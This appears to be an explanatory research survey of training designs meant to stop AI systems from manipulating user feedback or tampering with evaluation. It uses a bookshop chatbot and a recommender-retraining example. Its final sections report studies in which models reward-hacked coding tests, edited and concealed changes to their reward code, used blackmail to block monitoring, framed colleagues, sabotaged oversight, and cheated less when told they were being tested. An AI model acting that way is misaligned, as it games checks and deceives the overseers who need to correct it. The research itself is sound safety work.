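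For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The present Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three think staying stuck is worst. An AI system may therefore encourage either career. The rule never requires designers to compare how strongly different versions of Taylor feel, which is hard because their scores may not be on the same scale.

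The drawback is that the system often does nothing. It leaves Bob and Derek alone, but it also never nudges Diana. Any version the person could become has a veto, so a system that can change people in more ways may face more vetoes. Designers would also have to know the reward functions of versions that may never exist. If no action passes the test, the paper suggests asking whether anyone should build the system.

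### Four answers and three judges

The numbers in this example are invented. A customer asks a bookshop's chatbot for a thriller to read on holiday. The chatbot can honestly recommend a decent thriller, or describe a dull one as a masterpiece. It can also talk her into wanting celebrity memoirs, which the shop has too many of, or teach her enough about Russian novels that she comes to love them. A score of 0 means an answer is no better or worse than no advice.

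| Answer | The customer at once | The same customer after the holiday | The customer as she would have been without the chatbot, knowing how the holiday went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Overstating a dull thriller | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Talking her into wanting memoirs | 4 | 6 | −1 |
| Teaching her about Russian novels | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Training on immediate ratings favours overstating how good the thriller is. Ratings given in hindsight correct this, because the reader has now read the book, but they favour the memoirs, because she now loves memoirs. The counterfactual judge favours honest advice.

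That judge also gives the Russian novels only 1, although the customer would give them 5. As with the memoirs, she ends up loving a kind of book she wouldn't have chosen before. None of the three scores measures what matters, which is whether her taste changed through understanding or through pressure.

Designers could combine the last two columns, much as the penalty on preference shifts combines several versions of a user. Suppose the counterfactual score counts w times as much as the hindsight score. Honest advice then gets 2 + 2w, the memoirs get 6 − w, and the Russian novels get 5 + w. With equal weights, the novels get 6, the memoirs 5 and honest advice 4, so a chatbot that was bad at teaching would learn to sell memoirs instead of giving honest advice. The novels rank first, honest advice second and the memoirs third only if w is between 4/3 and 3. Designers wouldn't know this range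 in advance, and it would differ between conversations.

ParetoUD would rule out the overstated thriller and the memoirs because the customer's uninfluenced self scores both below 0. It could allow honest advice and the Russian novels if no other version of her objected. But if her uninfluenced self found the novels boring and gave them −1, ParetoUD would exclude them too.

### Comparing the routes

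An AI system can influence feedback in ways other than changing people's preferences. In the next table, "blocked" means that a design removes the incentive to use a route if the design's assumptions hold. Side effects can occur without an incentive, so their entries show whether the design limits the effects themselves. The protected reward function is the counterfactual kind, which is based on what people would have said under a default policy.

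| Route | Counterfactual oracle | Decoupled approval | MONA | Protected reward function | Path-specific objective | Preference-shift penalty | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting the record | Partly | Blocked | Partly | Partly | Open | Open | Open |
| Persuasive wording | Blocked | Open | Open | Blocked | Open | Open | Partly |
| Multi-step set-up | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Partly | Partly | Partly | Open |
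| Changed preferences | Blocked | Partly | Partly | Blocked | Blocked | Partly | Open |
| Hidden outcomes | Blocked | Partly | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Partly |
| Model error | Blocked | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partly |
| Side effects | Open | Partly | Partly | Open | Open | Partly | Partly |
| Slow influence across retraining rounds | Partly | Open | Open | Partly | Partly | Partly | Open |

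The counterfactual oracle blocks the most routes because nobody reads the answers it is scored on, but it can't replace an assistant whose work a person has to judge. A capable oracle might also hack the scorer, and its other answers still affect the people who read them.

Decoupled approval blocks corruption of the record as long as tampering shifts every rating equally. It only partly protects against changes in what the evaluator wants, because those changes usually favour particular suggestions. MONA blocks multi-step tampering but not single-step tampering.

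Under both methods, a step that hides an error receives only the evaluator's approval for that step, so the agent gains nothing from the better-looking results that follow. The evaluator still has to judge correctly that hiding errors is useless. Both methods also let her mark down any side effect she foresees. Neither prevents the agent from gaining her approval with a misleading explanation, because she has to read the explanation.

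A protected reward function keeps the agent from changing the standard it is judged by, and a path-specific objective keeps it from changing users' tastes. Neither ensures that the information used in the evaluation is true, so an agent could still gain from a faked camera image or a misleading headline. Both also allow accidental changes, which only the preference-shift penalty was designed to limit.

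Almost every design still lets the AI system exploit a model's errors, because most designs need a model to replace something people can't observe or have no time to judge. Hindsight simulation does a little better than the others because the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome, though the chatbot can still learn which products the simulation overrates.

### Slow influence through retraining

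Most of these designs describe a single round of training. In practice, developers deploy a model, collect new data and train again, so influence can build up between rounds even if no single round rewards it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues show how this can happen with a recommender that never plans ahead. For each video, the recommender predicts some long-term measure, such as how long the viewer will stay on the site, and it shows the video with the highest prediction. Developers repeatedly update the predictor using data from the latest recommender. This loop is a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that finds the best long-term plan. If the predictions are accurate enough and users behave consistently, the recommender ends up with the same plan that long-horizon training would find.

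Suppose a site can start each session with a cooking video, which people watch for 10 minutes, or an introduction to a political feud, which they watch for 5. After either one, the current recommender shows another 30 minutes of cooking videos. Starting with cooking gives 40 minutes of viewing and starting with the feud gives 35, so the site starts with cooking.

A few viewers who have seen the introduction find more videos about the feud and watch them for 60 minutes. The next recommender offers these videos to anyone who has seen the introduction. Sessions that start with the introduction now last 65 minutes, so the third recommender shows the introduction to everyone. Retraining has produced a two-step plan to get people hooked, even though no version planned ahead.

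MONA could fail in the same way if developers keep fitting its evaluator's approval to the latest agent's final scores. Approval would then play the same role as the predicted viewing time.

Designs that compare people with a baseline can miss gradual influence if developers remeasure users' "initial" preferences before each round. A shift too small to notice in one round could become very large after fifty. Keeping the oldest baseline avoids this, but that baseline becomes outdated as people change for their own reasons.

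### Whether evaluators should see outcomes

MONA excludes outcomes from training because a score that depends on later events rewards the steps that set up those events. Hindsight simulation shows the evaluator simulated outcomes, since the evaluator would otherwise have to rely on beliefs that the system may have influenced.

Suppose an agent chooses software for a company. It writes a report recommending a product, installs the product, and configures the dashboard that managers will use to judge whether the purchase worked. Under MONA, the agent gets no credit for good results on the dashboard, so it has no incentive to rig the dashboard to produce them. But an exaggerated report might win approval. If managers instead rated the agent after six months, exaggeration would earn nothing when the product failed, unless the agent had rigged the dashboard to hide the failure.

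Hindsight feedback suits a chatbot that gives one piece of advice and can't affect how anyone measures the result. MONA is a better fit for an agent that takes many actions and can access its own tests, especially if evaluators understand the individual steps.

An evaluator could look at a simulated continuation of each step and approve or reject the step before the agent takes the next real one. She would know more than she could have predicted alone, and real outcomes would still stay out of training.

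Whether the evaluator rewards the set-up would depend on who takes the later steps in the simulation. If the agent does, the simulation may include the rigged dashboard and its excellent results, so the evaluator would reward the set-up. If a trusted person or a weaker model takes over, the set-up should not improve the results, because they wouldn't exploit it. However, a brilliant step may also fail to improve the results if only the agent knows how to follow it up.

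Developers can also use real outcomes to check evaluators without turning the outcomes directly into ratings. If products that evaluators approved often fail, people can investigate why and revise the approval guidelines. This is slower than automatically fitting approval to outcomes, but it gives them a chance to notice when an apparent lesson is really a hack.

### Designs that combine

MONA and decoupled approval are easy to combine, since both use myopic optimization and ask evaluators to judge actions in advance. Adding decoupling to MONA would reduce the reward for tampering that takes only one step. It wouldn't help against persuasive explanations, which can mislead the evaluator under both methods. In general, combining designs adds little protection if they all rely on the same evaluator and she can be misled.

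Before approving a step, such an evaluator could get better advice by asking a counterfactual oracle what the step would lead to. Unlike the agent, the oracle has no incentive to persuade her. She would have to ask about outcomes that matter in themselves, such as how many power cuts a change would cause, rather than about the agent's score on a flawed test.

Hindsight simulation could also use a counterfactual judge, as in the last column of the bookshop example. This would guard against influence through both false beliefs and changed tastes. But developers would need one model to predict what happens and another to predict how an uninfluenced person would judge it, and the AI system could learn to exploit errors in either model during training.

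Some designs partly cancel each other out when combined. For example, a path-specific objective is designed to remove the incentive to control people's preferences. Adding a penalty for changing those preferences limits side effects but brings the incentive back.

### Models that don't follow their incentives

These comparisons concern what training rewards. A trained model may still behave otherwise, because many different models could earn the same rewards in training and then act differently elsewhere.

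In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by tricks such as ending the program before the tests ran. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system from being introduced and one where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Its behavior in these scenarios did not worsen in training runs where it never learned to cheat.

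In other runs, the training prompt described cheating as acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never cheated. The tasks and reward were the same in both sets of runs, so a causal influence diagram would show the same incentives. The difference in misalignment came from how the prompt described the rewarded behaviour. Changing the prompt may not work reliably, since Jose and Stastny note that another team found no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

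They also tried to teach the model that reward hacking was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents before it learned to cheat. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs on a combined index, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change it.

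Earlier work had shown that cheating can spread to the feedback channel. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with flattery. The model was then given access to its own reward code, which it had never been rewarded for changing. It changed the code in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of those. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change the code in 100,000 trials.

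Training the model not to flatter made tampering much rarer but didn't eliminate it. Tampering was rare even in this artificial set-up, where the researchers told the model that it was in training and gave it a private space to plan.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests. During training, it became more likely to deceive users about its tool use and to sabotage oversight, while a comparison model became less likely to do either. Both models scored 0% on the paper's main test of misalignment, so developers relying only on that test would have missed the change.

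These results make the open entries in the table more serious. An agent trained with MONA could still learn to hard-code test answers in a single step, which might make it more willing to tamper in situations where MONA gives it no reason to. But a design that prevents most cheating during training might also prevent more harm than its incentive diagram suggests. The experiments didn't use any of the designs compared here, so both possibilities are untested.

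Developers normally check a trained model by testing it, but it may behave differently in tests than in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

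For at least one recent model, however, merely mentioning a test seems to change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which the author calls very tentative, using a task designed to tempt Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the model's predecessor, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A developer who saw only the 7% result could wrongly conclude that the training method had removed the behaviour.

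Monitoring models in real use is also becoming harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

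The counterfactual oracle's random draw can also help with testing. If developers randomly choose which real tasks to audit only after the agent has finished them, the agent can't behave well only on those tasks. But the auditors still have to recognize tampering, and any harm will have happened before the audit.
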